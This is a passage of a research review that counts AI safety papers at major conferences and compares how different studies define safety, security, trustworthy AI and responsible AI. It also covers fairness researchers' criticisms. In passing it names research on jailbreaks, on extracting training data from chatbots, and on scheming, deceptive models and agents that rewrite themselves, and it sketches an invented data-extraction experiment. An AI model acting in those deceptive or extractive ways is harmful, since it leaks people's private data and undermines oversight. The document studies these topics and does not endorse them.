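Between 2023 and 2024 the number of safety papers rose 3.6-fold, while the conferences grew by 35%. Researchers submitted papers for the 2024 conferences between roughly August 2023 and June 2024, so they did much of the work after ChatGPT came out, and many had seen the jailbreak papers of summer 2023.

Some explanations that credit funding for the growth fit the dates poorly. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call opened too late to affect the 2024 papers, and the National Science Foundation was still announcing its first safety grants in late 2023. Some earlier money, such as Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2022 grants, arrived in time but reached far fewer groups.

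The Center for AI Safety's free computing cluster opened early enough to have contributed to the increase. But even if all 77 papers that the Center credits to the cluster for 2024 had appeared in the main track of these ten conferences, they would make up only 13% of that year's 580 safety papers. The Center may have influenced other researchers indirectly, for example through its benchmarks, but the cluster could not have produced most of the increase.

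The growth of language model research fits the dates better. In Hao and colleagues' count, the share of papers on large general-purpose models rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2024. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share on safety rose about sixfold, from 0.7% in 2021 and 2022 to 4.0% in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the two studies cover different conferences and some safety papers are about small models. But it suggests that safety research may have grown because language model research did, without a larger share of language model researchers choosing safety.

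### What the safety papers study

Most of these papers are on subjects that robustness and interpretability groups would recognise. Interpretability is the largest category, with 761 of the 2,182 papers. Another 422 are on red-teaming, 398 on alignment training, 127 on adversarial robustness and 124 on safeguards.

By contrast, 28 papers (1.3% of the total) are mainly about the dangers that people worried about catastrophe tend to emphasise. Fourteen are on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) and one on biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field does very little research on the catastrophes it cites to justify its work.

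The number is probably too low as a measure of interest in catastrophic risk. Each paper has one primary category, so a paper on jailbreaks motivated by worry about biological weapons counts as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a test of dangerous capabilities would naturally appear. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only 13% of the total. Researchers who joined the field after 2022 mostly worked on attacks, defences and interpretability, and few took up the older worries directly.

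The mix of topics changed as the field grew. Papers on interpretability and related efforts to understand models fell from 56% of the total in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% (about six papers) to 60% (about 770). Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason, fell from 18% to under 1%, and Silva and Oduro describe it as having almost disappeared. But the number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, at six of 34 in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025. Its share fell because people arriving from elsewhere worked on other topics.

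The safety papers' methods also look familiar. About 21% of the papers design an attack, 38% examine a model's internals, and 94% report automated measurements such as benchmark scores. This is roughly the competition over numbers that Hendrycks and his co-author hoped for in 2022.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work separately?

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in number in 2025, 1,282 to 1,213. Ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers throughout, but a growing share of safety papers appeared at conferences where ethics had once been the larger subject. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, safety made up 6.4% of papers in 2025 and ethics 4.2%.

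Roytburg and Miller studied the people involved. From 102,329 papers at twelve venues, they kept those whose title or abstract contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the ones about other subjects. That left 6,442 papers. They needed the second step because the keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 75 unrelated papers, the safety terms, which include words as general as "testing" and "validation", matched 41%.

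They then scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that were safety terms. A paper that matched "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "group fairness" would score two thirds and count as mixed. In total, 2,874 papers had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms and 609 were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that person's papers.

The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, but some of its other figures suggest that the two communities were not closed. Of the 4,564 authors in the collaboration network, each with at least two of the papers, 51% were mixed. Many trustworthy machine learning groups, which study both robustness and fairness, are probably in that half.

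Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-authorship links separate one researcher from another. Within five links, 24% of pairs of safety researchers were connected, compared with 17% of pairs with one researcher from each camp and 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would have been connected, so the division exists, but it is narrower than the headline figure suggests.

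Third, the most connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. With random labels the figure was 53%, so most of this concentration is normal for a research network in which a few senior people co-author many papers. These results all treat 2020 to 2025 as a single period, so they can't show whether trustworthy machine learning groups drifted away from ethics colleagues as they took up safety.

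### How the definition moves the result

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27% the same label in their first pass. They labelled 31% reliability, 32% general machine learning, and nearly all the rest ethics.

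The difference is mostly deliberate. Roytburg and Miller followed Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 agenda, which includes robustness. Silva and Oduro wanted the meaning that AI companies use when they decide which risks require action. A third definition, in ETO's *How we define AI safety*, is broader than either. ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it counts any research on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real use. This is how the written rules would treat four typical papers:

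| Paper | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers that make an image classifier misread a road sign | Reliability | Safety | Safety |
| A jailbreak for a chatbot | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Gender bias in a hiring algorithm | Ethics | Ethics | Safety |
| Training a model with differential privacy | Ethics | Ethics | Usually not counted |

The first two rows explain much of the growth in Silva and Oduro's figures. They class attacks on narrow vision models as reliability and attacks on language models as safety. A group that published three papers a year on fooling image classifiers until 2022 and three a year on fooling chatbots afterwards would go from zero safety papers a year to three, even if it used the same algorithms and never wrote the word "safety". They divide privacy work in the same way, classing protection of the training data as ethics and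 its extraction from a large language model, as Nasr and colleagues did in 2023, as safety.

This rule is defensible because attacks on chatbots and image classifiers have different goals. But it means almost no papers from 2020 will meet a definition built around highly capable systems, since there were hardly any such systems to study then.

Studies that define safety more broadly find much slower growth. *Brainrot* (2026) examined research related to generative AI at the main machine learning and language conferences, using a broad list of safety topics that included threats to mental health. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the papers it examined, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. The number of safety papers grew 3.3-fold while their share grew only 1.3-fold, so conference growth accounts for most of the change, which is nearly the reverse of what Silva and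 Oduro found.

From 2022 to 2025 the broad share in one study rose by about three percentage points, while the narrow share in the other rose by more than five over nearly the same period. If the narrow category falls within the broad one, the rest of the broad category must have fallen from about 8% of papers to about 6%, as one would expect if researchers were leaving older subjects for language model safety. However, the two studies used different methods, and the narrow count may include interpretability papers that the broad one leaves out, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

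Stanford's annual AI Index counts papers on "responsible AI", a common term in companies and policy for building AI with attention to its social effects. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 992 such papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, up 28.8%. The conferences in Silva and Oduro's study grew by 35% that year, so responsible AI's share of papers may have fallen while safety research grew rapidly.

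In the AI Index, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) lists security, safety and robustness among the dimensions of responsible AI, alongside fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability. But Stanford found 286 more responsible AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, while Silva and Oduro found 420 more safety papers. Stanford's method probably missed many of the new safety papers, unless the number of papers on other responsible AI subjects fell.

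Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in safety research from 2015, with strong growth in adversarial robustness and only slight growth in fairness and privacy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth since 2016. Many of the papers it reviewed are on safe reinforcement learning, which keeps a system from doing anything dangerous while it learns. Silva and Oduro classify some work of this kind as general machine learning because it uses safety terms in a different sense.

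### Old work with a new name, or new work?

A group's papers could be counted as safety research for the first time for at least three reasons. The group may have described the same research differently, applied its old methods to language models, or started studying questions that were new to it. A count of papers includes all three without distinguishing between them.

Relabeling can distort both counts of safety papers, in different ways. Roytburg and Miller score papers by the words in their titles and abstracts, which are what a group changes when it relabels its work. Silva and Oduro use a classifier that tries to identify a paper's main focus, so a single sentence about safety should be less likely to mislead it. But the classifier doesn't process the experiments, so an abstract that presents safety as an equal goal can still mislead it. They expected a separate reliability class to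 keep ordinary improvements from counting as safety, and it probably does for papers on image classifiers.

The 28 papers on catastrophic subjects suggest that few groups began on wholly new questions. But changing from image classifiers to chatbots is more than relabelling, because the group in the example above would have had to learn how to search over text and decide what counts as a harmful answer. Many researchers probably redirected their existing skills, and some probably also changed how they described their work. The counts don't show how many only changed their descriptions.

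Both studies also miss researchers who kept their old terminology and venues. Neither study includes the main computer security conferences, where some robustness researchers have always published. A group that moved its papers on attacks from a security conference to ICML would appear to have entered the field that year. Silva and Oduro's count also leaves out most of the workshops, where a researcher may well first try out a new description of her work.

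Following authors over time could settle more of this. Roytburg and Miller already have a list of 20,690 authors with their papers and years. Researchers could take those who published on robustness, privacy or explanation in 2020 and 2021 and read their 2024 papers. Authors whose later papers use the same data and models as before, and mention safety only in the introduction, relabelled their work, while those who kept their methods but changed their target redirected it. People would have to read whole papers, but a sample of 200 authors would be enough for a first estimate.

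### What about American universities?

None of the conference studies separates American researchers from the rest. The conferences are international, and Silva and Oduro describe all their authors together, wherever they worked. ETO does divide its figures by country, but those figures cover articles of every kind and use its very wide definition.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers worldwide published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number rose by 312%, but safety was still about 2% of AI research. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of the articles and 44% of the most highly cited ones. ETO trained a classifier on rough labels from rules that its staff had checked, and it warns that all the numbers are estimates.

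A later table on ETO's AI safety page covers 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |

The American share is 30% in the earlier edition and 21% in the one a year later, but the two figures aren't comparable. Thirty percent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles, more than the 11,829 in the later table, even though that table drops an early, small year and adds a recent, large one. ETO must have changed its data or its method between the editions, so only comparisons within each edition are safe.

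In the later table, American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. Its 66% increase over five years is modest beside the near tripling of papers at Silva and Oduro's conferences. ETO's definition covers robustness, explanation and bias, which American groups were already studying in 2019, so the United States had a large body of such research before ChatGPT. Any change in the narrow kind of safety research at American universities must have happened largely within that existing work, which again fits groups redirecting their efforts better than new groups suddenly arriving. This evidence is indirect, since the table doesn't show which articles were about language models.

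The American total also mixes universities with companies. Microsoft appears on 326 of the articles and IBM on 241. Carnegie Mellon has the most of any American university, with 646, followed by MIT with 452, Stanford with 445, Berkeley with 412 and Georgia Tech with 358. Those five account for at most a fifth of the American total. Four of them, including Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, also have more than 85 articles each in ETO's list of highly cited work. A high count may reflect a department's size and reputation more than any special interest in safety.

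The wide definition has also drawn complaints. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, covering an earlier edition of ETO's count, reported that the term "AI safety" had expanded beyond existential risk to include problems such as bias, which some in the field criticised and others praised. Someone who counts only research on extinction would find ETO's 2% much too high. A professor who has worked on robustness since 2015 might find Silva and Oduro's figure for 2020 too low, because their definition excludes her early papers.

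## How do safety, security, trustworthy and responsible AI differ as names?

Robustness, privacy and interpretability groups can describe the same research as safety, security, trustworthy AI or responsible AI. The names overlap, and people disagree about which includes the others. Each name is more familiar to some funders and reviewers than to others, so the choice affects who reads a proposal and what they expect from it.

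NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a convenient reference point. It comes from the agency's framework for managing AI risks, which NIST is now revising, and it gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- valid and reliable, which includes being accurate and robust
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
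- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST makes safety one part of trustworthiness. Hendrycks and colleagues did nearly the reverse in 2021 when they made robustness a part of ML safety, and ETO's definition of safety includes much of what NIST lists under trustworthiness. So a researcher in "trustworthy AI" and one in "AI safety" can each consider the other's work a branch of her own field.

### What each name covers

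NIST uses "safe" roughly as engineers do. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment, and NIST advises AI developers to learn from transport and healthcare. The National Science Foundation's safety programme used the word in much the same way when it funded research on robots and power networks. Open Philanthropy and the Center for AI Safety also worry about people losing control of AI, or dying out because of it. An engineer would consider a proposal about a robot that slips on ice to be safety research, but a grant-maker worried about deceptive models might not see its relevance.

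"Security" normally implies an attacker. NIST's examples are adversarial inputs, poisoned training data, and the theft of models or training data through a system's public interface. Most of what adversarial machine learning groups did before 2022 fits that list, and DARPA and NSF's cybersecurity programme funded them under the name "security". The name also suits computer security conferences.

Governments increasingly use "security" to mean protecting people from attackers who use AI. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as UKTN (2025) reported. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud. A professor who protects image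 classifiers from altered road signs works on security in NIST's sense, but that work contributes little to these priorities.

Even NIST does not always draw the line around security where Britain does. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans one part of its guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Tricking a chatbot into helping with a weapon would be a security problem for the British institute, but would probably fall under the second part of NIST's guidance. MeriTalk says the parts are separate because a system can be technically secure and still cause harm by giving wrong answers or making unsafe decisions.

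"Trustworthy" suits groups that study several of these subjects at once. The University of Pennsylvania describes the work of several people on the executive committee of its ASSET center as machine learning with fairness, privacy, robustness and safety guarantees. Conferences such as SaTML already use the name, but calling a system trustworthy is a broad claim. NIST warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic and that the characteristics can conflict, for example when a more interpretable model reveals more private information. Improving robustness alone may therefore not make a system more trustworthy.

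"Responsible AI" emphasizes the people who build and use a system. Companies and policymakers favor the term, and universities use it for centers concerned with social effects. NYU's *Center for Responsible AI* wants a future in which responsible AI is the only kind that society accepts. Penn State's *New research center will focus on socially responsible artificial intelligence* links the new center to understanding AI's social implications. Penn State had also led the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, so it used the two names for different purposes.

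The word in a center's name can be a poor guide to its research, though. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* describes a center that will draw on Empire AI, a project to make New York State a leader in responsible AI. The center's first listed aim is technical work on the "safety and security" of AI models.

### One experiment, four descriptions

Suppose a team sends 100,000 prompts to an open chatbot, at a cost of $200, and compares the answers with the chatbot's training data. In 400 answers the chatbot copies at least 50 words in a row, and 60 of these include somebody's private contact details. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is close to what Nasr and colleagues did in 2023.

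| Name | What the introduction would be about | Main result | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Alignment training that fails to stop the model reciting private text | Copying before and after that training | Safety workshops, ICLR's "alignment" area |
| Security | An attacker who steals data through the chat window | $0.50 per copied passage | Security conferences, SaTML |
| Trustworthy AI | One of several properties a dependable model needs | A leak rate of 0.4%, beside scores for bias and robustness | SaTML, TrustNLP |
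| Responsible AI | People who never agreed to appear in the training data | 60 people exposed, and what the developer did for them | FAccT, company policy staff, regulators |

The team could write the security paper from the data it already has. For the safety paper, it would also need to run the prompts on the model from before alignment training. If that version had copied text in 500 answers, the training would have removed only a fifth of the leaks. The trustworthy paper would need tests of other properties, and the responsible paper would need somebody to examine the developer's procedures for complaints and deletion. The extra comparison would address a slightly different question, so the safety paper would be more than the security paper relabelled with a new introduction.

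NIST's framework would put the theft of training data in this experiment under security and the exposure of individuals under privacy. The leak would be a safety matter in NIST's sense only if it put somebody in danger, for instance if the chatbot gave out the new address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband. Some AI safety researchers would call it a safety matter only if the leaked text could help cause a catastrophe.

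### How far has the word "safety" spread?

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), University of York safety researchers Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of safety has expanded in two ways. They took the idea of concept creep from psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread to new settings, such as workplaces and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, which he calls vertical creep.

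Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety engineering: a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Nobody can remove all risk, so people have to judge how much is acceptable. In AI, they argue, the meaning of safety has spread horizontally to other kinds of harm, including discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction. It has also spread vertically to less severe harms, from injury and severe trauma to anxiety, loneliness and dependence on chatbots. They think this happened mainly because AI can cause harms that older machines could not. For example, an AI system can reject thousands of job applicants because of their race.

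Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether the broader meaning of "safety" is good overall. One benefit is that developers may have to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The drawbacks include disputes about what belongs in the field and the risk that the word will stop meaning anything. After the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

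Their evidence consists of examples from papers, laws and government documents. They did not count how often people use the word in each sense, so the examples show that the wider meanings exist but not how common they are.

Which concerns count as later additions to AI safety depends on where its history begins. If it begins with engineering, both discrimination and extinction are recent additions. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, say that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". In that history, extinction was a concern from the start, and bias and privacy were added later. This second history fits the robustness groups better, because people worried about advanced AI were already using the phrase when those groups adopted it after 2022.

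Harding and Kirk-Giannini, philosophers at Stanford and Rutgers, asked which definition of AI safety the field should use. Under the simplest one, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this if asked, but that the field often operates differently. Some of its leading organisations describe their purpose in terms of civilisational risk. Others treat AI safety as a branch of engineering, which leaves out philosophical work on why a capable system might seek power.

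Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition should help reduce harm and explain why the field's projects belong together, and that the simple definition does both best. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned them from its training text, and a definition limited to catastrophe would hide that connection. Such a definition would also reward people for how they frame their work. Two teams could run similar experiments on a present-day model, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research.

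Their case that the simple definition would reduce more harm is weaker. They imagine a research community that adopts it and ranks every project purely by how much harm it is likely to prevent, then compare that community with others that favour catastrophic risks or engineering methods. The first community prevents more harm, but largely because of how they set up the comparison. A real field with a broad name would still have fashions and habits, and might neglect unlikely but terrible risks because they are harder to study. They reply that work on catastrophe would still get priority wherever it deserved it. They also suspect that such work would not prove more valuable than other work, which is the point their opponents dispute.

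Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety leaves out part of what people call responsible AI. It excludes questions about who should hold power over AI, and research on how AI could help people flourish. Holding a company to account is mainly about justice for people it has already harmed, although it may also prevent later harm. A fairness researcher who cares most about these questions would therefore not be a safety researcher in their sense, unless she also worked on preventing harm.

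They want safety funders to support projects that don't present themselves as reducing catastrophic risk, which Open Philanthropy had moved towards by 2025. They also want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* calls it a waste of time to debate the words as long as the US institute works on both misuse and technical risks. That may be right for a government body with a fixed list of tasks, but an academic field has no such list, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that its boundaries affect what researchers read, who they work with and which of them governments consult.

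### What peer-reviewed safety papers were about

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Bálint Gyevnár of Edinburgh and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon, is a review of published papers. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the kinds of risk each addressed; a paper could count under more than one kind.

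| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring, including models nobody can interpret | 72 |
| Systems built to the wrong specification | 66 |
| Lack of control, including misaligned goals | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration by learning agents | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite themselves | 20 |

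The few papers directly about extinction are in the last group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that "a vast array" of safety work deals with practical problems in current systems, and that people are wrong to see the field as mainly about existential risk. They give no percentage, but judging by the table, work on current systems is probably the majority.

The search terms partly explain that result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and the largest group includes papers on training accurate classifiers from wrongly labelled examples. The reviewers kept only papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive, but many of these researchers would probably still have called their subject robustness. The review also leaves out online forums such as LessWrong, where people who were worried about catastrophe published much of their work. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before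 most of the growth in safety papers at the large conferences. The review is good evidence that researchers were studying these subjects before the name "AI safety" became popular, but weaker evidence about what people mean by it now.

### Have groups changed their names?

Very few American robustness or privacy groups are documented as having renamed themselves. Most of the known examples are new centers choosing a name or old institutes adding "AI" to theirs. Renaming may have been more common than these records suggest, because a professor can change her group's web page without announcing it. Counting such changes would require comparing dated copies of many groups' pages from before and after ChatGPT.

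Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence had "safety" in its name from the start. The university and Underwriters Laboratories announced it in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, with $7 million from Underwriters Laboratories over three years (Northwestern University, 2022). The funder already worked on public safety, and its chief research officer told The Daily Northwestern that machine learning should meet standards based on "both safety and ethical considerations" (*Northwestern creates new research hub focused on artificial intelligence*, 2022). The word therefore probably came from product testing rather than fears about superintelligence.

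The center's description of itself has changed more than its name. The 2022 announcement gave its purpose as building "safety and equity" into AI. In November 2024, Northwestern University (2024) wrote "responsibility and equity" instead, although the center's director still spoke of preserving human safety. An undated page, Northwestern University's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence*, has "safety and equity". The different wording is weak evidence of a change of direction, since the 2024 article may have used "responsibility" as a synonym for "safety".

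Two other American universities changed their institutes without adopting any of the four names. The University of Rochester added "artificial intelligence" to the name of its data science institute. Stanford merged its two main institutes for AI and data science in 2026 and kept the name of its Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford University, *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, 2026). Neither institute is a robustness group, but both show that "AI" alone can be attractive enough. Government bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, interpret that institute's new name as a change of national priorities. The National (2026) reported that NIST has since dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium too.

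The clearest case of a research group changing its name is in Britain, where the Computational Privacy Group at Imperial College London became the AI Security and Privacy Lab. It chose "security" over "safety" and kept "privacy", which would make sense for a group that studies how systems leak personal data. The lab says its mission remains the same and the new name better reflects the direction of its research. Both can be true if the group had already turned to modern AI systems before it changed its name.

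## Why are fairness and privacy researchers uneasy about the safety framing?

Robustness researchers could call their work AI safety without giving up much, because most lists of safety problems included attacks and failures in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers who studied discrimination often found their subject missing from those lists, although many belonged to the same trustworthy machine learning groups. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of 21 research areas, for example, included neither fairness nor privacy. Critics have raised several objections to the new framing, some stronger than others.

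### Does safety take money from work on present harms?

Funders and lawmakers have limited money and attention. Critics fear that whatever goes to preventing future catastrophes is taken from work on harms that are already happening, such as a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care. Well-known figures have given them reason to worry. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Asked in a 2023 interview about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but how to spend money also depends on how likely extinction is and how much difference the money would make.

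Safety funding clearly grew after 2022, but it is less clear that fairness funding fell. Nobody appears to have published yearly figures for what American funders spent on fairness research. Ethics papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, so there was no obvious collapse. But the count is worldwide, and papers often rest on grants from years earlier, so a recent cut might not show yet. Silva and Oduro also mention attacks on research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, which would threaten fairness projects regardless of any concern about superintelligence.

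Much of the private safety money would probably never have gone to fairness, since Open Philanthropy gave it to reduce catastrophic risk, but fairness researchers may have missed the chance to compete for new money. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) argue that calls for technical topics, such as OpenAI's superalignment grants and Britain's Alignment Project, discourage researchers who study people before those researchers even write a proposal. Studies of people can also cost far more. One researcher they interviewed put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another lost a grant and could not run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

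*Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests and competition among the causes of the split between the two fields, but calls it simplistic to blame them alone.

Researchers who worry about biased decisions don't seem to worry less about human extinction. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers to rate four risks, and the researchers on average rated these two as more serious than the others. Technical researchers, social scientists and policy specialists largely agreed. But a grant-maker with a fixed budget has to choose between the two risks, and the questionnaire didn't require that.

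### The movements behind the field

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas that made AI safety a cause. They use the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the moral outlook behind the race to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the prejudices of eugenics remain widespread among people trying to build such systems, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their products harm marginalised groups.

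Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, which alarms fairness researchers because it can make present harms seem minor by comparison. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, a figure chosen only for illustration, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10¹⁰ lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts that calculation will rank almost any effort against extinction above ending discrimination in hiring.

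Where a worry came from doesn't show whether it is justified. Biologists can test whether a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, whatever the philosophy of the person who first raised the question. Many robustness professors also came to safety by studying attacks on chatbots, with military and NSF grants. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. They add that it is just as crude to caricature ethics researchers as denying that AI can do much.

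Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about priorities. A few donors chose the topics of much early safety research, and a donor who accepted the calculation above would have had little reason to fund fairness research.

### Who decides what counts as evidence?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP's summary of the research, they examined online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and concluded that the community sustains itself through practices that reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the field through a career adviser, learn from a forum's forecasts that time is short, and enter a contest whose judges believe the same forecasts, without ever having to persuade anyone who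 doubted them. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations bring these views into wider debates.

The Center for AI Safety's 2022 prizes, given for explaining how a paper related to existential risk, fit this description. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. A technical researcher in Bo and colleagues' study suspected that the safety community was prejudiced against work from traditional universities.

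The network has since lost some of its influence over the field. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, when national institutes in several countries joined a field that had depended on one donor. All the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted had passed review at established academic conferences.

The narrow view of evidence persisted after that change. About 1% of those safety papers study people and 0.4% audit a system, compared with 10.5% and 4.9% of ethics papers. But this seems to come more from machine learning than from effective altruism. Robustness groups scored defences by accuracy under attack long before they used the word "safety", and 69% of the ethics papers use automated measurements too. Ahmed's account therefore explains the forums and prizes better than it explains the conference papers.

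### Safety for whom?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?". They called for a sociotechnical approach, which treats the people and institutions around a model as part of what has to be safe. For example, testing an employer's hiring model on its own could show that it is equally accurate for men and women, but would not reveal that rejected applicants have no way to correct a mistake in their records.

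*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents that define safety differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms a safe system should avoid, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, concentrated on mass casualties and large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang thinks that talk of protecting all humanity hides the question of who is harmed. Vice President Harris raised that question at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit when she asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

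Wang doesn't want to abandon the word, because "safety" lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and define it broadly enough to include preventing discrimination. But a new definition doesn't by itself change anyone's research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think it is still unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice or how it differs from other safety work.

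### Harm to Black communities

Silva and Oduro argue more specifically that the usual definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They draw a parallel with the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican scholar who argued that Western thinkers take the wealthy white man as their model of a human being and then claim to speak for everyone. Before examining their collection of conference papers, they stated which results would contradict their argument.

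None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its title or abstract. If safety papers had done so as often as ethics papers, about 40 would have. This result depends partly on definitions, because the study's rules classified most papers on social bias in language models as ethics, as the study acknowledges. The wording of the 254 papers with a substantial focus on race is a better test, because the study recorded it separately from the category. Only three of those papers described racial harm in safety terms. Ethics papers rarely named Black communities either, with fewer than 2% doing so.

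Silva and Oduro's best evidence is that safety measures can do harm. They cite studies which found that methods for removing toxic language, detecting hate speech and aligning models harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of abusive messages but also blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 10% of those in African American English. It would score well on a benchmark that counts only blocked abuse. Researchers published their findings about such problems as ethics work, which people who build safety filters may never see.

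Silva and Oduro also criticise the safety frameworks in which AI companies say what they will do if a model gains a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Most of these frameworks have no comparable trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's requires an ethics committee to review unlawful discrimination at scale. Triggers are less suitable for discrimination than for abilities a model might acquire in future, because discrimination can begin on the first day of use and needs regular testing.

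Some critics now have support from organisations and funders associated with safety. Silva did most of this research on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Schmidt Sciences partly funded Kasirzadeh's work. Silva and Oduro's argument suggests one reason to accept such support, since the people left out by safety's narrow scope have an interest in changing it if it is likely to become the default for evaluating all AI. Funding may also be getting easier to win, as a researcher who reviews grants told Bo and colleagues about promising movement towards funding sociotechnical work.

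### What do privacy researchers object to?

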